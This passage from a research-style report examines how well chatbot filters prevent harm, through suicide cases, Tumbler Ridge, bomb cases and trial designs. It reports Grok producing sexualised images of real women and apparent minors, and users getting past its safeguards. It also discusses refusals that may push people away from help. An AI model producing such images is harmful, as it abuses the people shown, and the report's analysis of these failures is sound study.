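In the same test, one model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because the service hosting it filtered the content. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored every blank reply as safe, even though a user might take one as being ignored.

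Rein and colleagues don't claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm, and they couldn't have tested this because their users were simulated. More broadly, an August 2026 review of 119 papers on mental-health harms from chatbots concluded that it remains unclear how several known faults affect users, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). To measure real-world harm, a developer would need to follow real users over time, using the study designs that a later section describes. Deaths alone would be too rare an outcome for most such studies.

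### When a chatbot is the only confidant

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop, in which she had discussed her suicidal thoughts with a chatbot therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but NPR reports that it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

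If ChatGPT had refused to discuss suicide with Laura Reiley's daughter, it might have ended the only conversation in which she was telling anyone the truth. But Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The record of the conversations can't settle which is right, because both are claims about what would have happened if ChatGPT had not kept talking to her. The case does show that someone with a therapist and a close family may still confide only in a chatbot.

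A poor refusal may do harm. Rein and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help, and participants in Marchant's focus groups said much the same about restrictions on social media. A scripted message with a phone number may also feel like a refusal, especially to someone who has already tried the number or is afraid to call.

Whether the message is worth that risk depends partly on how many people act on it. After the rapper Logic released a song named after the US crisis line's phone number at the time, calls to the line rose substantially, and suicides fell during the periods when people discussed the song most on social media. But the song told a story of someone getting through a crisis, and millions of people heard it, so a few standard lines in a chat window may not have the same effect. Pornhub's warning chatbot led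 very few people to contact a counsellor, though it addressed a very different problem. The UK trial in which most people followed GPT-4o's advice excluded people in crisis.

A small difference in risk could determine whether a scripted message prevents more suicide attempts than it causes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a chatbot they are thinking about suicide, and it answers each of them with only a scripted message. Twenty people contact a crisis line who otherwise wouldn't have, and each becomes 10 percentage points less likely to attempt suicide, which prevents two attempts. Another 100 stop confiding in anyone. The message causes one attempt if that makes each of them 1 point more likely to attempt suicide, and three if it makes them 3 points more likely.

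A model can withhold details of methods, the restriction with the most evidence behind it, and still continue the conversation and respond to the person's distress. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a suggestion isn't enough for someone who intends to die, and that they need to reach a human trained to assess the risk. Continuing the conversation gives a chatbot more chances to help them reach one. But it may also make telling another person feel less necessary, which Reiley thinks happened to her daughter.

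## Incident records and output counts from AI services

Little of the evidence on blocked content comes from records of working AI services. Most of these records are either counts of a service's output before and after a new restriction or accounts of single cases, such as the conversations Sophie Rottenberg left on her laptop. Counts can show that a restriction changed the output, and case accounts can show how a safeguard failed, but neither directly shows how much harm a filter prevented. Counts come much closer when the output itself is the harm.

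### Grok and images of real people

In August 2025, xAI gave its chatbot Grok a "spicy mode" for making adult images on its website. Grok also has an account on the social network X, where users could reply to a photograph of a woman they didn't know and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. These requests multiplied in December.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, collected without selecting for any type of content. It found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people were women. About 2%, or roughly 400 images, showed someone who looked under 18, though not always in minimal attire. Plain requests worked, so users didn't need to trick the system. By 13–14 January, the share showing minimal attire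 had fallen below 10%.

A lot happened in those two weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | 53% of sampled images on X show people in minimal attire |
| 3 January | Elon Musk warns that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face consequences |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
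| 13–14 January | The share on X is below 10% |
| 14–15 January | X announces technical measures to stop Grok putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 19 January | Most of 2,000 conversations with Grok that AI Forensics analysed contain nudity or sexual activity |

### Why counting these images comes close to counting injuries

An image of a real woman undressed without her consent does harm as soon as it appears under her own photograph, whereas a bomb recipe does harm only if someone uses it. That was the usual situation on X, where 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in AI Forensics' data were replies to somebody else's post.

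The value of c in the formula for harms averted is therefore close to one for such an image. Raising c from 0.001 to one in the first worked example would raise the number of harms prevented from 1.9 to 1,900. A developer can estimate the harms prevented without injury statistics if it knows how many of these images a filter stops and how many people then make them elsewhere.

The count of images showing "minimal attire" is still only a surrogate for abuse. It includes pictures that adults requested of themselves and misses other degrading images, such as those that remove a Muslim woman's hijab, an example AI Forensics gives. Ten images of one woman also add as much to the count as one image each of ten women, although the harm is not the same. And if a user makes an image in private and never shares it, the woman may never find out. AI Forensics argues that the law should punish making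 such images even then, but the injury differs in kind from public humiliation.

### What the fall in Grok's images leaves open

AI Forensics reports the share of images that show minimal attire, but the number of such images matters more. Before 9 January, verified users, most of whom pay for a subscription, made 22% of Grok's images on X. Afterwards they made virtually all of them. If those users kept making as many images as before and everyone else stopped, there would be 22 images in mid-January for every 100 in December. At most 2.2 of them would show minimal attire, compared with 53 before. The number of such images would then have fallen by about 96%, compared with 81% for the share. The true fall in number would be smaller if many people subscribed to keep using the tool.

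It's also unclear which measure worked, because the paywall, Musk's warning and the filter all came within two weeks, along with threats from several governments. Still, the restrictions probably caused most of the fall on X. The first sample came from the height of a craze that would have faded somewhat anyway, but a craze rarely loses four-fifths of its share in two weeks, and heavy press coverage would normally draw more people to try the tool.

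Random error is a smaller concern than whether AI Forensics collected both samples in the same way. The group doesn't state the size of its mid-January sample, but a few hundred images would be enough to distinguish 53% from 10%.

*Grok’d*, an analysis by another non-profit, CIR, shows how much results depend on the collection method. CIR found 1,641 requests for Grok to generate images in a single hour on 7 January, and classed 98% of those about women as sexualised. This is much higher than AI Forensics' 53%, partly because CIR searched by keyword, so its sample contained mostly the kind of requests it was looking for. CIR acknowledges this bias. Its count is also a poor basis for a daily estimate (multiplying by 24 gives about 39,000 requests), because one hour may not be typical of the day and a keyword search misses requests worded differently.

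CIR's sample is more useful for judging how hard the requests would be to block. More than half used similar or repeated wording, so even a crude filter could have caught many of them. The rest would be harder to block. On 9 January, CIR's analysts found two ways users were getting round the existing safeguards to make child abuse images, and it took them only 15 minutes.

CIR also suggests that basic safeguards work, because ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale". But Grok posted its images on a public network where anyone could count them, while ChatGPT delivers images privately to the person who asked, so abuse of ChatGPT is harder to see. Some of the difference is probably real, but public posts can't show how much.

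The largest gap in the evidence concerns displacement. After X introduced its paywall, CIR found that anyone could still make such images on Grok's own website without logging in. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics later analyzed 2,000 conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some showed politicians or people who might be minors, and AI Forensics reported these to French regulators.

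These conversations prove that a substitute existed, but not that people moved to it. Grok's website already had a mode for adult images, so sexual content would be common there even if nobody had come from X, and some of the people in the images may not be real. To estimate the substitution share, a researcher would need the number of sexualised images of real people made on the website before and after 9 January. xAI could get this number from its logs, but the logs wouldn't show how many people turned to open-weight image models.

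Moving to the website might also change how much harm each image does. An image made there doesn't automatically appear beneath the victim's post, so fewer people may see it. But AI Forensics notes that images and videos from Grok's separate tool were far more explicit than those on X. The move might therefore mean that fewer women are humiliated in public but some are harmed more severely.

### A banned account and a school shooting

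The best-known case report about an AI service concerns Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a local teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

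Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users failed to detect. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and passed it to the police.

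O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had been revising its referral rules for several months. The new rules take into account that someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under these rules if it found the account today. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

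In June 2025, the classifier flagged an account that deserved attention, and the reviewers confirmed that the account had broken the rules. An evaluation of the classifier would have scored this as a correct detection. The failures all came after that, in steps that recall doesn't measure.

Better detection may achieve little on its own. Suppose, as a rough model with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 90% of future attackers, reviewers refer 20% of those to the police, and the police stop half of the people referred. This would prevent 9% of attacks (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5). Raising detection to 99% would increase that to only 9.9%, while doubling the share referred to 40% would increase it to 18%. The real rates may be very different at each step.

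Referring more people to the police also produces more false alarms. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year flagged for violence, and 10 belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule refers 200 accounts, including 5 of the 10. A looser rule refers 2,000 and includes 8. Under the looser rule, the police hear about three more attackers and about 1,800 more people who would never have hurt anyone, including many novelists and angry teenagers. Some users might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, which could be good or bad depending on how it responds to them.

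### What is still alleged about Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree that the account was flagged, reviewed and banned, and that there was a second account, but they disagree about what happened inside the company. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds the claim that company leaders overruled them. The plaintiffs say the decision lay with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, which its chief strategy officer calls "absolutely false".

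No court has tested these claims. On 18 November, OpenAI asked a US federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Its lawyers are also trying to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed. In Canada, OpenAI has asked a court to review a demand by British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports.

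Nobody has made public what Van Rootselaar wrote or how ChatGPT replied, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Without those messages, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT encouraged her, whether a filter blocked any of its answers, or whether she discussed violence at all on the second account. The plaintiffs' lawyer says the chatbot was helping to plan murders, but that is also still an allegation. So the case provides fairly good evidence about detection, bans and referrals, but almost none about filtering what a model writes.

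British Columbia's government, one of the plaintiffs, claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". The known facts are consistent with either outcome. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the shooting, and officers had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act (CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026)). A warning from OpenAI might have led them to look for guns, or it might have led only to another visit, eight months before the attack, that changed nothing.

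A coroner's inquest should provide more facts. It will examine the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons, and access to mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). An inquest can establish what the police knew and what powers they had, but it can only provide a guess about what they would have done with one more report.

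### Bomb-making instructions before chatbots

People worried about dangerous instructions long before chatbots existed. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress asked for a study of published bomb-making information. The US Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone who wanted such instructions could easily get them. The Library of Congress alone held at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, and one website listed more than 110 texts.

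The department also asked whether criminals used this material. In at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996, federal investigators recovered instructions that the suspects had got from the internet. That is about three cases a year. In many other cases, police found printed manuals in suspects' homes. The department treated possession as circumstantial evidence of use. This is reasonable, but a suspect who owned a manual may not have needed it.

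These cases can't show how many bombings the instructions caused. Bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, while instructions were spreading, but the department wrote that it had "no empirical data" on what share of the rise, if any, came from easier access to information. Based on cases its investigators had seen, it still expected published instructions to keep playing a "significant role" in future attacks.

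Congress then passed a law against teaching people to make bombs. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law applies only when the person giving the instructions intends them to help a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient plans one. Books and websites for general readers mostly remained legal, so availability didn't drop suddenly in a way that would let researchers measure the effect.

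With so many sources, the substitution share for ordinary bomb-making instructions was probably close to one in 1997, so a library that removed its copies would have prevented very little. The report can't show whether a chatbot helps more than manuals do, by answering follow-up questions or correcting a beginner's mistakes. The uplift trials tested this for biology, and their results depended heavily on the task.

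### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

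OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave Livelsberger information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Outsiders can't check this because, according to Information Age's *ChatGPT used to plan Vegas Cybertruck blast*, the police published some of his questions but none of ChatGPT's responses. If OpenAI is right, a refusal would probably have delayed him only a little, since he could have used a search engine. But ChatGPT could still have helped by saving him the effort of collecting the facts.

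Livelsberger's background makes it less likely that the chatbot's answers had a large effect. He was an Army special forces soldier who had served twice in Afghanistan, and he probably knew more about weapons than most people who might ask a chatbot about them. A week after the explosion, officials still weren't certain what had set it off, which makes it hard to connect the result to any particular answer.

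On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched explosives in January. The department did not name the application, so it isn't publicly known whether the application had a filter.

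Prosecutors alleged that Bartkus also had a human helper. They charged Daniel Park with sending him large amounts of explosive material and said Park stayed with him for two weeks, when the two men ran experiments. The department stresses that a criminal complaint is only an allegation. If the complaint is right, Bartkus had materials and a collaborator, either of which could matter more than a chatbot's advice.

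Bartkus may have had another source of information. Investigators who searched Park's home found handwritten notes about explosives (Kyabram Free Press' *Man charged over US fertility clinic bombing*). This suggests that a chatbot's refusal to answer Bartkus's questions would not have stopped the attack, because he could have asked Park. But the public account doesn't include when Park wrote the notes or where he got their contents. If he copied them from a chatbot, they would be evidence of AI's influence rather than of an alternative source.

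The information was probably available elsewhere in both cases, though the evidence for this is OpenAI's own statement in one and a prosecutor's complaint in the other. Neither case establishes that the attacker would have failed without AI. They do show that people preparing attacks consult chatbots, which developers had assumed but few public cases had confirmed before 2025.

### Incident databases

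The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms from AI. Its entry on the Las Vegas explosion reproduces a press report, with the police's account and OpenAI's reply. An archive like this helps researchers find and compare cases, but it is limited to what journalists found out.

Wording can also make a weak claim look stronger. The Justice Department's press release on Palm Springs reports that Bartkus "researched" how to make explosions with an AI application. A news report in the AI Incident Database says that, according to prosecutors, the chatbot "helped them devise recipes for explosives". Someone can ask a chatbot a question without getting a useful answer, so a researcher who coded the entry from the news report would record a contribution by the chatbot that the press release doesn't establish.

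The number of incidents means little without a denominator, such as how many people asked similar questions and hurt nobody. If chatbots have no effect on violence and a quarter of adults use them, about a quarter of attackers will have used them too. If use doubles, so will the number of attackers who use chatbots, and the database will record more incidents even though AI caused none of them. The count will rise further as police learn to search for chat logs. Cases in which the attacker got specific help are better evidence than cases of mere use, but investigators seldom publish enough detail to tell them apart.

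Incident databases don't record prevented attacks. Suppose ten people plan attacks with a chatbot's help, and a filter leads nine of them to give up, but the tenth gets around it and kills someone. The database will contain one entry, which describes a failure of the filter. A useless filter that let all ten through would produce ten similar entries. A reader can't tell the two filters apart from what the entries describe, and the number of entries helps only if the reader also knows how many people were planning attacks.

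### Lawsuits as evidence

In September 2026, Harrison Dupré counted more than 50 lawsuits accusing OpenAI's chatbot of harming users or people around them. Thirty were new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and seven others over the same shooting had been filed in April. A single event with many victims can cause a rise that large, so the rise is almost no evidence of how often chatbots contribute to violence.

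Publicity also affects who sues. Days after newspapers revealed that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account, the law firm Edelson cited their reports in an advertisement inviting people who had lost someone or been injured to get in touch (Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026)). The firm's founder now represents many of the victims. A similar case that no journalist noticed would be much less likely to reach a court or a database built from the news.

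Lawsuits can be more informative than press reports because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal messages. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, such records could show what the reviewers recommended and what the chatbot wrote. If the judge dismisses the suits first or seals the records, the public may learn little. Until such records are released, researchers have mostly the complaints and the defendant's replies, both written to persuade.

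### Developers' reports of misuse

AI companies publish reports about accounts they have caught misusing their models. These reports draw on information that journalists and courts rarely see, including blocked attempts. They come closest to recording prevented harm, but they record only that the company interrupted the misuse. The company knows it closed an account, but usually doesn't know whether the user gave up, opened another account or went to a rival. Before February 2026, OpenAI could have listed its ban of Van Rootselaar as a success in such a report.

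Totals are hard to interpret, because a company that bans twice as many accounts may have more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. Companies also choose which cases to describe in detail. They have reasons to publish impressive catches and to leave out embarrassing failures and methods that others might copy.

Even basic counts would help, but they are often missing. In the letter, O'Leary explains how OpenAI decides whether to call the police, but gives no figures for the accounts it flagged, reviewed or referred. Readers therefore can't tell whether the shooter was one of a hundred users whom reviewers judged similarly in 2025 or one of a hundred thousand. Reporting a hundred users to the police would have been easy to justify, but reporting a hundred thousand would have meant investigating a great many harmless people, with no assurance that the police would have recognised the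 dangerous one.

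## How a developer could measure the effect on common harms

A developer that plans its measurements before it changes a filter could learn far more than outsiders can from lawsuits and incident records. Self-harm, harassment, sexual images and fraud are common enough that a large service could detect a change in how often people get hurt.

### Naming the outcome and the people affected

The developer should first decide what counts as harm and who suffers it, because a filter often blocks one person to protect another.

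| Harm | Person the filter blocks | Person harmed | Outcome to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | The user | The same user | Attempts and deaths |
| Harassment | The harasser | The target | Threats the target receives by any route |
| Sexual images | The person making the image | The person shown | People shown in newly circulating images |
| Fraud | The fraudster | The person who pays | Money lost |

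Self-harm is the easiest of these harms to track because the flagged user is also the person at risk. With fraud, the developer can see a user's request for a fake invoice, but the victim may never have used the service.

Incident databases contain too few cases for a developer to measure a filter's effect on injuries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general articles, it found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Counts this small might not visibly change even if a filter halved the true number of injuries.

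The developer should also commit to one main outcome and one time period in advance, such as a first suicide attempt within a year. If it measures twenty outcomes and picks the best afterwards, one of them will probably look good by chance.

### Writing down the chain

Next, the developer can list everything that has to happen for the filter to affect the outcome, and measure as many of those steps as possible. For self-harm, the user has to reveal the risk, the classifier has to detect it, the chatbot has to reply well, and the user has to do something different as a result.

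Most tests evaluate only the chatbot's replies. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers. The chatbots failed 43.3% of its safety criteria, but only 24.9% when they had instructions written with teenagers in mind. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted an average of 15.1 warning signs per test conversation in companion apps and 5.0 in general chatbots. Both results suggest changes worth trying, but neither study measured harm to real users.

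The process can also fail earlier, when the classifier misses a user at risk. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which examined 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, describes a user who set up a code in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm and red meant being about to do it. When the user later sent only the colours, the classifier didn't flag the messages, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly. A trial that enrols only flagged users would leave this person out.

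The US Veterans Health Administration has measured a similar chain. Its REACH VET programme uses an algorithm to score patients for suicide risk, and clinicians contact those in the top 0.1% at each facility. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians tried to reach 43% of these patients in March 2017 and 86% by December 2018. They succeeded in 71% of the later attempts, so they reached about 61% of the patients the algorithm identified. If such a programme fails, figures like these can help evaluators tell whether staff failed to reach people or reached them without helping.

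### Choosing a comparison

Four comparisons are practical for a developer, and they differ in what they ask of users at risk.

| Comparison | Procedure | Main assumption | Main weakness | Ethical for users at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Give groups of users the change in random order | Users who have it don't affect those still waiting | Ends when the last group gets the change, so it misses slow effects | Yes, if the developer couldn't launch for everyone at once |
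| Holdout | Keep a random few percent of users on the old version for months | The groups don't affect each other | Withholds a possible benefit | Only if experts seriously doubt that the change helps |
| Two active responses | Randomly give each flagged user one of two responses that experts consider safe | Chance alone decides who gets which | Can't show whether either is better than no response | Usually yes |
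| Threshold comparison | Compare people just above and just below the score that triggers the filter | People can't control which side they land on | Covers only borderline cases | Yes, because it changes nobody's treatment |

A staged rollout works well for a fraud or harassment filter that a company is already adding country by country. The rollout should last long enough for early effects to fade. In a field experiment that Ofcom reviews, Twitter prompted people to reconsider offensive tweets. People who saw the prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets, but the effect shrank over time.

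When users affect one another, the developer can randomise whole towns or friendship networks instead of individuals. People in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With groups of 10,000, even a ρ of 0.0001 roughly doubles the sample.

Holdouts are easiest to justify when the new version is less restrictive. If a developer suspects that its filter blocks too many medical questions, it can loosen the filter for some users and keep a holdout on the stricter one. A holdout from a filter on sexual images of real people is much harder to defend, because the people in the images can't consent to the experiment.

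For people in crisis, it is usually best to compare two active responses. Companies already respond differently. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that, under policies as of February 2026, Google's Gemini redirected high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI's ChatGPT offered empathy alongside a referral. A developer could randomise flagged adults between a referral alone and a referral with continued conversation, and withhold details of suicide methods from both groups.

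Clinical researchers have run trials of this kind. In *Single-session dialectical behavior therapy skills training versus relaxation training*, Ward-Ciesielski, Jones and colleagues (2016) gave suicidal adults who weren't in treatment one session of either coping skills or relaxation training. *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm* recruited people through the survey company YouGov. One group filled in a planning sheet about avoiding self-harm, and the other filled in one about exercise.

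A comparison of two responses can still mislead if both are poor. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) randomised 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care alone, or to usual care plus an offer of either care management or online training in coping skills. Over 18 months, the risk of self-harm was 29% higher among those offered the training than among those given usual care alone (97.5% interval 2% to 64%). Offering care management made no clear difference.

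If the researchers had compared only the two offers, care management would have looked better, and a health system might have paid for it even though it did no better than usual care. A developer should therefore include its current response as a third arm. The developer should also appoint an outside board to watch the results and stop the trial if one arm is clearly doing worse.

### How many people a trial needs

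In a hypothetical example, 1% of the users whom a self-harm classifier flags attempt suicide within a year under the current response, and the developer hopes a new response will lower this to 0.9%. By the formula given earlier for suicide trials, a trial would need about 148,000 people per arm to detect that drop with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The developer would expect about 1,480 attempts under the current response and 1,332 under the new one.

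The figure of 148,000 people per arm holds only if the developer learns of every attempt. If it learns of only half, the observed rates are 0.5% and 0.45%, and the trial needs about 297,000 people per arm. If only 10% of flagged users agree to be followed, the developer has to flag almost 3 million people to get two arms of 148,000.

OpenAI's estimate of about 1.35 million at-risk ChatGPT users a week suggests that it could find enough participants for the trial. A service with a million users and the same rate would flag 1,500 people a week, so filling both arms would take almost four years, even if everyone agreed to take part and nobody was flagged twice. Smaller companies would have to run a trial together.

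Making the groups unequal can reduce the number of people who go without the new response. With a 5% holdout, the trial needs about 81,000 people in the holdout and 1.5 million outside it. The larger trial is worthwhile for a large company, since adding people to the larger group costs little if the researchers use existing records.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

REACH VET also provides a real example of a comparison around a threshold. McCarthy and colleagues compared patients in the top 0.1% of risk, who qualified for the programme, with those in the next 0.2%, who didn't. They also applied the algorithm to records from before the programme existed, to see what happened to similar patients without it.

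A before-and-after comparison would have badly overstated the benefit. The share of identified patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before identification and the six months after. But it also fell by 7 points among the earlier patients, who had no programme to help them. Past attempts raise a patient's score, so much of the fall was probably regression to the mean.

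After subtracting the changes in the comparison groups, the team estimated that the programme reduced the share by 2 points, or by 5 points after adjusting for age and sex. It's worrying that such a simple adjustment more than doubled the estimate. The groups' attempt rates also followed slightly different trends before the programme began.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) found no clear effect on deaths. Over 12 months, the estimated risk of suicide was 25% higher with the programme, but the interval ran from 6% lower to 67% higher. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference would take about 1.4 million patients. They note that people who die by suicide tend to be older than those who survive an attempt, are more often male, and use more lethal methods. A response that prevents attempts may therefore do less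 for the people most likely to die.

A developer could run a similar study on a chatbot. Suppose that a classifier scores messages from 0 to 1, and that a score of 0.60 or more triggers a new crisis response. The study would have five steps:

1. Publish the range of scores (0.55 to 0.65), the outcome and the analysis before looking at any results.
2. For each consenting user, find the first message that scores within this range, and leave out anyone who has already triggered the response. Keep users on the side where that message landed, even if they later reword it.
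3. Count suicide attempts over the next year, whether or not the person still uses the service.
4. Fit a line to the attempt rate on each side of 0.60, and measure the gap where the two lines meet the threshold.
5. Repeat the analysis at scores where nothing changes, such as 0.57, and with attempts from the year before the message. A gap in either place is a sign that something is wrong.

The invented results below show why the lines matter.

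| Score | People who attempt suicide within a year |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.80% |
| Just under 0.60 | 1.00% |
| 0.60 | 0.90% |
| 0.65 | 1.10% |

The rate drops by 0.10 percentage points exactly where the response begins, and this drop is the estimate of the response's effect. Comparing average rates on either side of the threshold would make the response look harmful, because people with higher scores are at higher risk. If scores are spread evenly, the average rate is 0.90% (0.95% − 0.05%) below the threshold and 1.00% above it.

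Estimating the height of a line at its end takes more data than estimating an average. If scores are evenly spread, the study needs four times as many people as a randomised trial, or about 590,000 on each side of the threshold. If 40% of the people just below the threshold soon send another message that triggers the response, the observed drop shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06 points, and the number of people needed almost triples.

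Several things would invalidate the result:

- **Rewording.** A pile-up of scores just below 0.60 would suggest that users have learned to avoid the response.
- **A shared threshold.** If 0.60 also triggers a message to a parent, the study can't separate the two effects.
- **A change of classifier.** If the developer retrains it halfway through, a score of 0.60 no longer means the same thing.
- **Unequal follow-up.** If the response makes people more willing to answer a survey, more of their attempts will come to light.

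The developer could avoid most of the increase in sample size by randomising people who score between 0.55 and 0.65, while everyone above 0.65 still gets the response. This tie-breaker design would need only about 148,000 people per arm. It is ethical if clinicians disagree about whether borderline messages call for the response.

### Following people off the service

All of these comparisons require the developer to keep track of people after they close the app. A follow-up survey is the cheapest way to do this, and the AI Security Institute used one to find out whether people had followed GPT-4o's advice. *Social impact made simpler*, which describes advice to Ofcom on measuring the effects of Britain's Online Safety Act, recommends a short set of life satisfaction questions for children and young people. It also suggests asking how upset they felt the last time someone treated them hurtfully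 online.

Surveys are a riskier way to measure severe harm because the people who were hurt may not reply. Suppose 100 people in one arm attempt suicide and 30% of them answer the survey, while 90 people in the other arm attempt suicide and 40% of them answer. The developer would count 30 people in the first arm and 36 in the second, so a 10% fall would look like a 20% rise.

Health records avoid much of this problem. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the protocol for the trial of care management and skills training, explains that the researchers randomised everyone they identified from their records into three groups, then offered help to two of them. They found attempts in medical, insurance and death records, so they could include people who ignored the offer. This mattered because only 31% of those offered care management and 39% of those offered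 training took part actively.

An AI developer can't copy this design directly, because it doesn't hold its users' medical records and shouldn't link to them without permission. It could ask a random sample of adults for that permission when they open an account, well before any crisis. People who agree may differ from those who don't, but the comparison between arms is still fair if they agree before the developer assigns them to a response.

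The linked records should include emergency department records and death registers. Ward-Ciesielski and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people who die by suicide had no contact with mental health services in the year before their death, so psychiatric records alone would miss many of them. Hospital records also miss untreated suicide attempts.

Helpline contacts are easier to count. The developer can give each arm of the trial its own link or phone number, and the helpline can report how many people used each one without naming them. But a call doesn't guarantee the caller's safety, and some callers would have found the helpline anyway.

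For the other harms, researchers have to measure what victims experience. They can ask people who have been harassed to record any harassment they receive on every platform, since a harasser blocked on one may move to another. Official reports are less reliable because people file more complaints when the reporting button improves, even if the amount of abuse hasn't changed.

An image generator can store a digital fingerprint of each picture it makes, and other platforms can search for matches. This would show how far its images spread, but not how many people made similar images with another tool. Counting those cases requires help from victims and the hotlines that receive their reports. Only organisations with legal authority should handle images of children.

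Fraud victims' complaints to banks and police record how much they lost. Researchers could match a phone number or payment account in a complaint with text that a fraudster asked the chatbot to write. Many victims never complain, and many complaints contain nothing to match, so the total would be too low. Researchers could still compare the randomised groups of accounts fairly if victims were equally likely to complain in both groups.

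### Measuring displacement

To measure displacement, a developer could recruit a panel of users who let researchers track their phone and computer use, as Nielsen's panelists did in the Parler study. The researchers could then calculate the substitution share the same way one can from the Parler study's figures.

Suppose a company tests a stricter filter on diet advice that might encourage eating disorders, using a panel with 10,000 people in each arm. The chatbot gives such advice to 300 people with the old filter and 60 with the new one, or 240 fewer. The number who get it elsewhere is 100 with the old filter and 196 with the new one, or 96 more. The substitution share is therefore 96 ÷ 240, or 40%. The true share could be higher, because the panel would miss advice that people see on a friend's phone.

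Panels don't work for fraudsters and harassers, who are unlikely to let researchers watch them. For fraud and harassment, the developer can send a sample of blocked requests to rival models and search engines to check whether they give equivalent help. This shows how easily a blocked person could find a substitute, but not how many people look for one. The better measure is the total harm to victims, whatever tool the offender used.

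### Counting the harm a filter causes

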